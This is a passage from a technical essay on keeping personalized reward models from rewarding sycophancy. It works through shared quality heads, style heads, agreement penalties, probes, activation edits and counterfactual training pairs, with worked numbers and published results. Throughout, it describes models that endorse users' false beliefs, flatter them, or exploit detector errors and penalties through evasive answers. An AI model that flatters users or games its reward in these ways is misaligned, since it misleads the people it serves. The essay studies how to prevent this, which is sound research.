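If two answers match in style, the bracket is zero and the difference in reward is just the difference in q, which contains no user weights. Nora and Omar could have opposite weights on a feature that measures trust in antibiotics in the unrestricted linear model, but this model has no such feature for them to weight. If q is 1.5 higher for the correction than for the endorsement, it is 1.5 higher for both of them, whatever they chose in the past.

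The restriction does not stop Nora's beliefs from influencing her choices, and it can cause the model to attribute that influence to the wrong weight. Suppose again that she picks a short, endorsing answer over a long correction 9 times in 10, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.20. Since q contributes −1.5 to that difference, the model needs a brevity weight of 3.70 to fit her choices, while her true weight in the earlier example was 1.30. If q rewarded the truth more strongly, the model would need an even larger brevity weight.

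A short correction still scores 1.5 higher than a short endorsement, as intended. But suppose q scores the evasive reply "Ask your doctor what's suitable" 1.5 below the long correction. With a brevity weight of 3.70, the evasive reply beats the long correction by 2.20, so the model still rewards leaving Nora's mistake uncorrected, even though the personal term excludes agreement.

Crossed pairs reduce the error here too. If half of Nora's pairs compare a short correction with a long endorsement, and she chooses at the rates given earlier, the fitted weight falls to about 1.66. The developer can also cap the weights. If brevity is scored as 0 or 1 and its weight is limited to 1, a short answer cannot outscore a long one whose q score is more than one point higher. Nora would get somewhat longer answers than she likes, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

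### Systems that come close

Reward models with named heads already exist. HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset, contains human ratings of each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and developers have trained models to predict each rating separately. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model, combines scores on many such attributes using weights that depend on the prompt. Replacing those weights with a user's own would personalize the model, but a user could then end up with a low or negative weight on correctness. The restricted design prevents this by putting correctness into q, where no user's weights apply.

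Barreto and colleagues suggest a similar extension to their reward-feature model, in which developers could add handcrafted features for agreed metrics, such as safety and factuality, to the learned ones. In the restricted design, the added features would need the same fixed weight for everyone.

Other systems, such as Eldagla and colleagues', add a personal deviation to weights shared by the whole population. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes the same split for an image generation system, where it helps most when a user has supplied only a few choices. The shared term corresponds to q, and the deviation resembles w_u. In both systems, however, the deviation applies to the same features as the shared term. If those features encode a position on vaccines or a taste for flattery, the deviation can reward it.

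Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the two parts further in *From Correctness to Preference*. They train agents that plan and use tools, for example to help people shop, and give each attempt a quality reward and a personal reward. They normalize each reward separately, then add them with fixed weights. Normalizing the personal reward with the user's own history keeps users whose rewards vary widely from dominating training.

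Zhang and colleagues' personal reward model has two branches, one for a person's own interests and one for conformity, meaning a tendency to follow what is popular. Training pushes the interest branch towards less popular items and penalizes overlap between the branches. Zhang and colleagues rightly warn that the branch structure alone does not guarantee a true separation and that the overlap penalty does not prove one. Conformity to the crowd also differs from an assistant's agreement with its user, and the model adds the two branches together before it scores anything. The personal score can respond to anything in the text of an action, so the system offers no protection against flattery.

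### When a style head carries a position

Nora and Omar are guaranteed the same ranking of same-style answers only if the style heads ignore the positions the answers take. A head for warmth would probably learn from human ratings, and raters may find a reply warmer when it agrees with the user. The head would then score agreement along with tone, and users with a high weight on warmth would get more of both. This is the same mixed feature as in Lena's case, but the label "warmth" makes it look like a pure style feature.

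Counting tokens avoids that problem, because a token count contains no opinion. But length can still predict the position a response takes. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts whose author the forum had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the author were on average 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Rewarding brevity would therefore tend to select endorsements, unless q penalized them enough to offset this.

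They also ran an experiment that is almost a direct test of the restricted design with a single style head. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on the reward

R(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

where R is the score from a public reward model. This is q + w_u · s for a user who likes short answers, with λ as the strength of her taste. The table gives the reported averages for the policy without the penalty and with the strongest one, λ = 8.

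| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The policy's responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and much less accurate. Stated confidence is part of a response's substance, so rewarding a pure style attribute changed the substance. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging. Multiple-choice accuracy and the rate at which the policy gave in to users showed no statistically significant change.

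The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, and it applied the same penalty to every prompt. A weight fitted to a real user might be milder. The result is still strong evidence against assuming that a style head is safe because it measures only style. Training a policy to score well on that head can make its responses worse in other ways, depending on q, and here q did not reward accuracy enough to preserve it.

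### When the shared head rewards agreement

The restriction applies only to the personal term. The shared head q takes the whole prompt as input, including any opinion in it, and is trained on pooled choices. If raters favour responses that match the user's views, q can learn to reward agreement for both Nora and Omar. Restricting the user weights does not prevent this, because q does not use them.

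ODIN's approach makes this easy to overlook because q contains whatever predicts the choices and isn't captured by another head, which can include agreement. If a developer's q were one of the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested, it would tend to score some users' mistakes above the corrections.

Results from Eldagla and colleagues suggest that the shared part may matter more than the personal one. They fitted their model to 200 users of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs per user. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed held-out accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shared part accounted for the entire improvement of about three points over the public reward model they started from. If real systems behave similarly, most of their learned preference for agreement will also be in the shared part.

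A developer could treat agreement in q the way ODIN treats length, by training a separate head to absorb it and then discarding that head. This would require labeling every training response for agreement, which can't be done by counting tokens. It could also remove the reward for agreeing with people who are right. Agreement penalties, which act on q directly, have the same problem.

### Why zero correlation is not enough

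ODIN's length term aims for zero correlation, which is weaker than independence. Let z describe how a response treats the user's view: −1 if it disputes the view, 0 if it takes no side and +1 if it endorses it. Suppose that the three are equally common. The covariance of z and z² is

E[z³] − E[z] · E[z²] = 0 − 0 · (2/3) = 0

so the two are uncorrelated, yet z fixes z² completely. A head that scored z² would reward a response for taking a side, whichever side it was. A correlation term aimed at agreement would find nothing to correct. Rank correlation would miss it as well, since the relationship goes down and then up.

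Suppose next that the policy almost never disputes what users say, so that only 0 and +1 remain. Then z² equals z, and the correlation is now 1. The head now rewards endorsement over neutrality, although its parameters haven't changed. The correlation depends on the responses used to measure it as well as on the reward, and training a policy changes those responses.

Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models and tested them on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. When they pooled the answers to all the prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four state-of-the-art models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. ODIN, which preferred the longer response in 73 percent of pairs, may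 be another case in which a pooled correlation hides a length preference within prompts.

The orthogonality term also has a limitation, because orthogonal weights are weak evidence that a quality head and an agreement head measure different things. The covariance between the two heads is W_Q Σ W_Lᵀ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features h. When the weight vectors are orthogonal, this covariance is zero if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but usually not otherwise. For example, if two features have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8, and each head uses a different one, the weight vectors are orthogonal but the heads' scores have a correlation of 0.8.

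Mutual information is a stricter measure than correlation because it is zero only when two quantities are independent. For z and z² it is about 0.92 bits. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier to predict which of two responses is longer from the reward model's internal features, and trains the reward model to make that prediction harder. On RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. That was the lowest of the methods compared, though some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers are sometimes better. The method has a stronger theoretical basis than ODIN, but it can remove only what its classifier detects.

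### Named heads or learned features

The developer could fix and name the style heads in the restricted design, or let a network learn them from many users' choices. Named heads give more control, because a developer can test whether a head for length measures length, and Nora can see and change her weights. Labels also rule out the rotations described earlier. With only five or six weights to fit, the developer can estimate them more accurately from a few dozen choices.

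However, a list of named attributes can include beliefs as well as styles. *EXACT* (2026) presents a method that personalizes a model's responses as it writes them, using a fixed vocabulary of attributes that includes "formal", "concise" and "vivid" but also "utilitarian", "hedonist" and "collectivist". Putting weight on "collectivist" favors a position. Some attributes also overlap, such as "direct" and "concise", which both encourage brevity, so a user's choices may not determine how to divide the weight between them. A developer who wanted only style would have to remove the worldviews and then decide about borderline entries such as "critical" and "modest", which can change how firmly a response contradicts the user.

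A fixed list misses tastes nobody thought to include. Nora might like dry humour, or an analogy before the explanation. Learned features can pick up such tastes without anybody naming them.

A fixed list may reduce accuracy only slightly, as evidence from Eldagla and colleagues suggests, but the size of the loss is still an open question. They also tested their learned personal terms on PRISM, in which people from 75 countries rated responses to value-laden prompts, and found no reliable gain there either. In Community Alignment, even users with at least 200 pairs showed no reliable gain. When they fitted new users from only five pairs, accuracy was about 1.2 points lower than when they used the population's weights for everyone.

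The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. On artificial users with opposed tastes, a user's own fitted direction predicted 91 percent of choices, compared with 52 percent for a single shared direction. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent, so each user had enough pairs to detect a strong signal. The researchers could have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the underlying reward model represents differently. They also report that a preprocessing bug affected the published accuracies of LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, which weakens the earlier evidence for learned features.

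These results weaken the main argument for learned features, which is that they improve accuracy enough to justify their extra freedom. They don't show that named style heads would do better, because nobody compared the two on the same users. Where the gain is that small, a developer worried about rewarding agreement loses little accuracy by starting with a few measurable style heads and capped weights. The developer can add learned features later, one at a time, if each improves predictions for real users and its score stays the same when a response switches to the other side of an issue.

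## Penalising or removing the agreement signal

Even when a reward is split into heads, the shared quality head can still give higher scores to answers that confirm a user's mistakes. A developer can keep the learned reward as it is and deduct points when a response agrees with a false view. A more invasive option is to edit the reward model's internal activations so that agreement affects the score less. Both methods need a reliable way to recognise agreement, which is the main difficulty.

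### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues worked out how large the deduction should be. On prompts that convey a false view, their corrected reward is

r_corr(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) · A(x, y)

As before, A(x, y) is 1 if the response agrees with the user's view and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ(x) is the number of points deducted for agreeing on prompt x. The reward stays the same on all other prompts. The goal is only to keep training from making the policy endorse the false view more often than the starting model did.

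The right penalty depends on two averages over the starting model's responses. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing responses and m₀ the average among the rest, where β is again the price of drifting from the starting model. If the starting model agrees with probability p, the trained policy agrees with probability

p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Deducting λ from every agreeing response multiplies m₁ by e^(−λ/β). Agreement returns to p when the reduced m₁ equals m₀, so the smallest sufficient penalty is

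λ* = max(0, β · ln(m₁ / m₀))

In the paper's notation, the factor in front of the logarithm is 1/β. The penalty is zero where training would reduce agreement anyway.

Suppose the starting model endorses Nora's view of antibiotics 40 percent of the time, with m₁ = 3, m₀ = 2 and β = 1. Training raises the rate to 1.2 / (1.2 + 1.2), or 50 percent. The formula gives λ* = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, which reduces m₁ to 2 and brings the rate back to 40 percent.

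Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that meet the condition, this correction produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that uncorrected training would have produced. The penalty scales down the probability of every agreeing response by the same factor, so it changes how often the policy agrees without changing the relative probabilities among agreeing responses or among responses that correct the user. If the reward also taught the policy to write clearly, it will still do so after the correction.

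However, the optimal policy in this sense still endorses Nora's mistake 40 percent of the time. A penalty of 1 would cut the rate to about 27 percent. The minimal penalty doesn't produce belief invariance either. In the earlier table, the agreement-rewarding model scored the endorsing answer 2.0 and the correction 0.5 for Nora, and the reverse for Omar. For Nora, λ* is 1.5, which gives her two answers equal reward, while the correction still scores 1.5 higher for Omar. Giving both users the same margin would take a penalty of 3.0.

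A separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. Agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Suppose there are two equally common misconceptions, each endorsed by the starting model 40 percent of the time, with m₁/m₀ equal to 4 for one and 0.5 for the other. With β = 1, a single penalty of about 0.46 keeps the average at 40 percent, but the trained policy endorses the first misconception 63 percent of the time and the second 17 percent. The penalty would therefore do little to help Nora if she held the first misconception.

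Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their correction. They leave open how much better it would do than cruder penalties and cite an earlier experiment to support the single-penalty version.

### A probe that detects sycophancy

In that experiment, Papadatos and Freedman (2024, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*) used a linear probe as the detector, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the reward model's internal activations. They trained it on about 400 labelled examples from four sources: opinion questions about language research, film-review snippets, open-ended questions, and comments on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike.

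A probe trained only on the opinion questions classified all agreement as sycophantic, so Papadatos and Freedman added the film reviews. In those examples, the user says whether a snippet is positive or negative, and the assistant's answer counts as sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant are wrong, so agreeing with a correct user is not penalised. In the opinion data, though, every agreeing answer still counted as sycophantic, even on contested questions. The chosen probe classified 94 percent of held-out examples correctly.

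They then subtracted λ · S from the reward, where S is the probe's raw score. S is negative for answers the probe classifies as non-sycophantic, so the subtraction raised their reward. They set λ so that, across 32 comments on the same poem, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward. This is a rule of thumb for balancing the two scores and is unrelated to the condition that determines λ*.

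In the test of the penalty, a language model commented on each poem three times: with no opinion from the user, after "I really like the poem", and after "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged whether each opinion made the comment more positive than the neutral version. One assistant, Starling-LM, was more positive for 70 percent of the poems when the user said they liked them and 7 percent when the user said they disliked them, a gap of 63 percentage points. An assistant that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap near zero.

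When Papadatos and Freedman used UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, to select the best of up to 32 comments, the gap widened as the number of candidates grew, but with the penalty it narrowed. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model trained only on synthetic preferences, the gap narrowed even without the penalty, and the penalty narrowed it further.

These results are encouraging but limited. Both reward models date from 2023, and the test closely resembled the poem examples in the probe's training data. In those examples, the sycophantic comments were positive or negative and the others were more neutral, so a probe could have classified them by detecting strong feeling. Selecting lukewarm comments would also reduce the gap, but it would frustrate a user who likes blunt criticism. Papadatos and Freedman did not try reinforcement learning, and they left measuring any loss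 in other aspects of performance to future work.

### Editing the reward model's activations

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to remove biases from inside five reward models: four recent ones with up to 8 billion parameters, and an older one based on the DeBERTa language model. For each bias, they collected responses with and without the unwanted feature and subtracted the average final-layer activation of one group from that of the other. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p. They then replaced each activation vector h with

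h − (p · h) p

before the model computed its reward. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the edited vector is (0, 4). Whatever the model encoded along p can no longer affect the score.

The edit worked well for length. Before the edit, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a correct maths solution above an incorrect one 81 percent of the time if the correct solution was concise, but only 56 percent if it was wordy. Afterwards, the figures were 82 and 76 percent. Hedging a correct answer had lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points, and the edit nearly eliminated that drop. It also reduced some models' preference for answers in particular list positions. Together, these edits lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

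Agreement was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added a guess to each question ("I think the answer is ...") and computed p from responses that repeated the guess and responses that gave another answer. The table shows averages over four question sets, calculated from their results. "Caves" is how often a model that had ranked the right answer first switched to the user's wrong guess. "Helped" is how often a model that had been wrong switched to the user's correct guess.

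| Reward model | Caves, before edit | Caves, after | Helped, before edit | Helped, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% | 64% | 44% | 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% | 35% | 47% | 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% | 18% | 44% | 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% | 50% | 82% | 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% | 24% | 39% | 27% |

Across all five models, caving fell from 44 to 38 percent, while the share of wrong answers that the models corrected when given a correct guess fell from 51 to 27 percent. On grade-school maths, the edit raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's caving rate from 76 to 89 percent.

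Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with signals the reward model needs. But a reward that ignored the user's guess would have both rates at zero, since the guess could not change its ranking, so losing the benefit of correct guesses isn't necessarily a fault. The loss does matter when users know more than the reward model does. The clearer failure is that the edited models still favoured users' wrong guesses so often.

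Reward models score text partly by how closely it resembles the writing of particular language models, and Fein and colleagues also put this bias in the resistant group. The correlations are weak, averaging about 0.1, but one pairing reaches 0.37. A personalized model could inherit this preference even if no user has expressed it.

### Whether agreement has a direction of its own

An edit that removes sycophancy can preserve warranted agreement only if the model represents the two separately. Fein and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier on the reward models' final-layer activations to distinguish agreement with wrong guesses from agreement with correct ones. Its AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A classifier that distinguished wordy from concise answers scored 0.84 to 1.00. At that layer, most of the reward models barely separate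 the two kinds of agreement.

Results on chat models are more encouraging. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, which found the diverging directions described earlier, used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the models could answer correctly without a hint. It independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response praised the user. In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B, a single direction distinguished sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUC above 0.97. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to the directions for both kinds of agreement throughout the network.

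To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers added a multiple of each one to the activations as the models generated text. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed no other behaviour by more than 1.0. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering towards praise changed praise by 38.8 points but also changed another behaviour by 7.9. On harder questions, where the researchers did not check that Qwen3-30B could answer them correctly, the effect on sycophantic agreement was still 4.5 times the effect on other behaviours.

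In the main experiment, the unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims, so the researchers increased sycophancy rather than reducing it. This shows that a model can become more sycophantic while its genuine agreement stays the same. It is weaker evidence that a developer could remove sycophancy from an already sycophantic model without changing its genuine agreement.

The two studies' results may differ because they examined different layers. Papadatos and Freedman's probe was more than 90 percent accurate in layers 12 to 25, while Fein and colleagues examined only final layers. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions moved somewhat closer again from layer 30 onwards. A reward model might therefore distinguish the two kinds of agreement in its middle layers and lose much of the distinction before it produces a score. If so, a probe in the middle layers would detect the difference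 better than one at the end.

Question difficulty may matter just as much. If a question is too hard for a model to determine whether the user's claim is true, the model has little basis at any layer for distinguishing genuine agreement from sycophancy. The chat-model study excluded such questions from its main experiments, but Nora will ask some of them.

Because praise is independent of agreement, penalising agreement may leave flattery untouched, so a developer who wants less of both has to measure both. A personalized model could also keep compliments for a user who enjoys them without giving more false answers, as in "Great question, but antibiotics won't help."

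### Applying a penalty to one user's reward

The size of the penalty has to reflect Nora's own weights, because m₁ and m₀ depend on her reward. Calculating λ* from her full reward accounts for both her weight on an agreement feature and her personal weight on a position, whereas a penalty that cancelled only the agreement feature would miss the second. This takes little compute in the linear design, because the system can calculate the features of a set of sample responses once and then apply each user's weights.

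The developer should subtract the penalty after fitting Nora's weights. Otherwise, the fit may compensate by overstating her preference for brevity, as in the restricted design. Editing the activations before fitting carries the same risk.

#### Beliefs that the prompt doesn't mention

The correction applies only when a prompt conveys a false view, so it doesn't affect a position feature that favours the myth when Nora asks a neutral question. A detector could infer her belief from past conversations, but the developer would then be keeping a record of her beliefs to stop the reward model from favouring them. When the detector guessed wrong, responses would be penalised for agreeing with views she doesn't hold.

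The correction already requires developers to know which claims are false, so they can use a simpler solution. If Nora states a false belief, agreeing with her means asserting something false, so the developer can penalise the false assertion itself. The penalty applies whoever asks and however they phrase the question, which means it covers neutral prompts and nobody has to work out what Nora believes. However, this works only for claims someone has checked.

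#### Users who are right

Penalising all agreement with unchecked claims could easily make answers worse. Suppose 90 percent of users' claims are true, the starting model gives the accurate answer 90 percent of the time, and the reward scores accurate answers 0.6 higher than inaccurate ones. With β = 1, training without a penalty cuts the error rate from 10 to 5.7 percent. If the reward also deducts 1 point from every agreeing answer, the error rate falls to 2.2 percent for users who are wrong but rises to 14.2 percent for users who are right. The overall error rate is then 13 percent, higher than before training.

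The film-review labels in Papadatos and Freedman's probe were meant to prevent this. It is unclear whether they did, because the poem test had no correct answers, so it couldn't show what happens to users who are right.

#### Optimizing against the detector

Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make mistakes and that optimization may exploit them. Users often imply their views or reveal them through selective framing, so a neutral answer can be hard to distinguish from a soft endorsement. Even a detector that catches 90 percent of endorsements may not be good enough. If 10 percent of a policy's responses endorse the myth, 1 percent of all responses will be endorsements that escape the penalty. If the reward model scores those above all other responses, best-of-40 selection will return one of them 33 percent of the time.

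Even with a perfect detector, the penalty can also steer the policy towards bad answers that don't count as agreement. Consider a starting model that endorses Nora's myth 20 percent of the time, says "Ask your doctor what's suitable" 20 percent of the time, and corrects her in the other 60 percent. The rewards for these answers are 2, 1.5 and 1, and β is 1. The formula sets λ* at about 0.85, which keeps endorsements at 20 percent and so meets the condition on agreement. But evasions rise from 20 to 28 percent, and corrections fall from 60 to 52 percent.

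Lamparth and colleagues warn about this kind of substitution. They prove that a tester cannot always tell from scores on a fixed set of test responses whether a penalty will succeed, cause substitution or lower true quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The same corrected reward can have any of these effects, depending on which starting model the developer trains with it. Their training experiment penalised length, so it doesn't show how often an agreement penalty would backfire.

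They recommend testing a reward correction with at least two starting models, on the responses that the policy produces after training or best-of-n selection. With a personalized reward, results can also vary by user, because each user's weights push the policy in a different direction. Evasive answers are often short, so a penalty that works for the average user could fail for someone who, like Nora, prefers short answers. A developer should therefore include users with strong style preferences in the test, and count responses that correct the user or evade the question as well as those that endorse the user's belief.

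## Training on pairs that differ only in style or only in position

An agreement penalty corrects a reward model that has already learned to favour agreement, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A developer can instead use counterfactual augmentation, which changes the training data so that favouring agreement no longer helps the model predict the labels. The developer makes pairs of responses that differ in one attribute, labels them according to how that attribute should matter, and adds them to the ordinary preference data. For example, many of the added pairs could contrast a short endorsement of a myth the user believes with an equally short correction, and the label would always favour the correction. A model that rewards agreement will keep getting these pairs wrong.

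### The invariance behind the method

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what such training aims for. Let X be an input, such as a prompt and response, and let Z be something that affects the input but shouldn't affect the prediction. X(z) is the input that would have existed if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

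f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

Belief invariance is the case in which f is the reward and Z is the user's belief.

A dataset contains only one version of each input. It includes Nora's question about her cold as someone who trusts antibiotics, but not the same question from a Nora who doesn't. A developer can write the missing version or check the existing data for statistical patterns that an invariant predictor would produce. Veitch and colleagues derived these patterns and found that they depend on how the data arose. Suppose the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and an outside factor influences both the label and Z. An invariant predictor's scores are then independent of Z. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's star rating shapes what she writes, the scores are independent of Z only among inputs with the same label.

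A predictor can pass these checks without being invariant. For example, a reward might give agreeing answers +1 on health and −1 on law, and dissenting answers the reverse. If the two subjects are equally common, agreeing and dissenting answers have identical score distributions, yet changing any answer's position flips its score. Written counterfactuals avoid this problem because they compare the scores of two versions of the same answer.

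In an early attempt to reduce sycophancy with synthetic data, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) changed the policy without using a reward model. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* studied Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were more likely to adopt a user's view on questions with no correct answer. Models also agreed with incorrect sums that they could otherwise identify as incorrect if the user agreed with them first. To reduce this behavior, the researchers trained the models further on public language tasks, with examples that encourage the model to give the right answer whatever opinion the user expresses.

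This data can teach a policy to disregard an opinion in the prompt, but it does not change a preference stored in a user's weights. Later training on a reward that favours agreement could also undo what the policy learned.

### Matching the scores of different groups

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied the statistical approach to reward models. They sort responses into groups by the unwanted attribute and minimize the average of

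−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, and P_m is the distribution of rewards in group m. The sum covers every pair of groups, and λ sets the strength of the added penalty. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over a family of smooth functions. With a suitable family, it is zero only when the distributions are identical, so it is stricter than ODIN's correlation term. It would detect the head described earlier that rewards a response for taking either side, because that head would score neutral responses differently from the rest.

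In the sycophancy test, each prompt contains a question, the user's suggested answer and a statement that the user isn't sure. Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response in 80 percent of pairs and in front of the rejected response in the other 20 percent. They trained reward models on these pairs, used each one to train a policy based on Llama-3 8B, and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which all 50 responses contained the phrase.

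| Reward model | All 50 responses contain the phrase |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.7% |
| Penalty across all responses | 62.6% |
| Penalty within chosen and within rejected responses | 19.8% |

The analysis by Veitch and colleagues suggests why separate comparisons worked better. Wang and colleagues added the phrase based on which response had won, so good responses contained it more often. Even a reward that ignored the phrase would therefore have scored responses with it higher on average. A penalty across all responses discourages that harmless difference.

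Real agreement raises the same problem. Suppose 90 percent of users' claims are true, each claim gets one agreeing and one dissenting response, and the reward is 1 for accurate responses and 0 for inaccurate ones. Agreeing responses then average 0.9 and dissenting ones 0.1. Training the model to give both groups the same distribution of rewards would make it reward accuracy less. Among accurate responses, agreeing and dissenting ones already get the same reward, so a developer should compare the two only within groups of equal accuracy.

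The experiment is weak evidence about sycophancy. The user's suggested answer was always correct, so "Yes, you are right" was true, and the test measured a verbal habit. The 19.8 percent is also less reassuring than it looks, because a policy that used the phrase in 97 percent of its responses to every prompt would use it in all 50 responses for only about 22 percent of prompts. Counting a phrase also misses subtler flattery. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that suppress counterevidence or build a response around the user's assumptions without any explicit marker of agreement.

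A badly chosen penalty can make a model worse. Wang and colleagues also trained policies to classify reviews, on data where every positive review mentioned a particular topic. On restaurant reviews that mentioned price, separate penalties for chosen and rejected responses raised accuracy from 71 to 99 percent. On film reviews that mentioned comedy, the same method lowered accuracy from 76 to 56 percent, while a penalty across all responses raised it to 89 percent. Veitch and colleagues had earlier trained a product-review classifier with the penalty meant for the other causal direction. Swapping positive and negative adjectives changed its predictions more than when the classifier was trained with no penalty.

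### Re-pairing existing responses

Augmentation can reuse existing text. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines a prompt's chosen and rejected responses with those from two other prompts picked at random. The six responses form 15 pairs, one of which is the original. In eight of the new pairs, only one response belongs to the prompt, and it is labelled the winner. In the other six, neither belongs, and the label is a tie.

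Most responses that win under the prompt they were written for therefore also lose or tie under a different one. Features that don't change with the prompt, such as length or bold type, then no longer predict the label.

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and a model that reads two responses together and outputs the probability p that the first is better. The target t is 1 if the first is better, 0 if the second is better, and 0.5 for a tie. The standard loss for such targets is −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p). Many off-topic pairs are too easy to be useful, so they kept only those on which an ordinary model's prediction differed from the target by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs.

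Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent, but accuracy on its reasoning questions fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent. Liu and colleagues then trained policies on pairs labelled by each model. The policy trained on the robust model's labels wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 52.5 percent instead of 33.5 percent. The ties contributed little, since without them the win rate was still 51.7 percent and the score on a separate test of two-turn conversations was slightly higher.

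For a personalized reward, this method removes the wrong preference. Re-pairing suppresses Nora's taste for brevity because it applies whatever she asks. Agreement depends on whether the response matches her view, which an off-topic prompt doesn't test, so an answer that endorses her myth still scores higher than any answer to somebody else's question. Re-pairing might discourage stock phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", which can open almost any answer, but the endorsement that follows would still be rewarded.

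The method could still help train the shared quality head in the restricted design described earlier, because the style heads could learn length preferences from other data.

### Rewriting one attribute at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine off-topic ties with rewritten answers in a method called Crome. A language model first lists the attributes that ought to determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or degrade one of them, and the better version wins. For ties, the method places two answers under an unrelated question. The loss is

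−Σ log σ(d) + λ · Σ [−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two rewards. The first sum covers pairs with a winner, with d measured from loser to winner, and the second covers ties. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1 and kept only the added pairs that an ordinary model got wrong or was unsure about.

They used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the rewriting and trained several reward models. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy for the models built on Gemma-2-9B. A pairwise model takes both responses as input together, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each response separately, as personalized reward models usually do.

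| Training data | Pairwise | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| Re-paired responses (RRM) | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 85.5% |

The rewriting model matters. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B in that role, the pairwise model's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points.

Srivastava and colleagues also rewrote losing answers to match the winners' content while keeping their original style, then trained the reward model to score each pair as a tie. Of the variants they compared, the model trained this way was the most robust to paraphrasing, irrelevant text and similar disturbances. These pairs are also nearly what a personalized reward needs, because the two answers have the same content in different styles. For Nora, the developer would replace the tie with her own choice. However, Crome's tests did not measure agreement with the user's beliefs, so the gains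 in accuracy don't show that it reduces sycophancy.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) trained reward models against sycophancy and four other biases. For each bias, they selected preference pairs in which neither response showed it, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and left the preference labels unchanged. They then fine-tuned four public reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per bias, adding some ordinary pairs for two of the biases.

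They tested the reward models on 100 pairs of responses per bias. In each pair, GPT-4o had exaggerated the bias in one response. They recorded how often the models preferred the biased response and how often the models' preference differed from that of the majority of three human judges. The table gives the changes in both rates after fine-tuning, in percentage points with 95 percent confidence intervals.

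| Bias | Preference for the biased response | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
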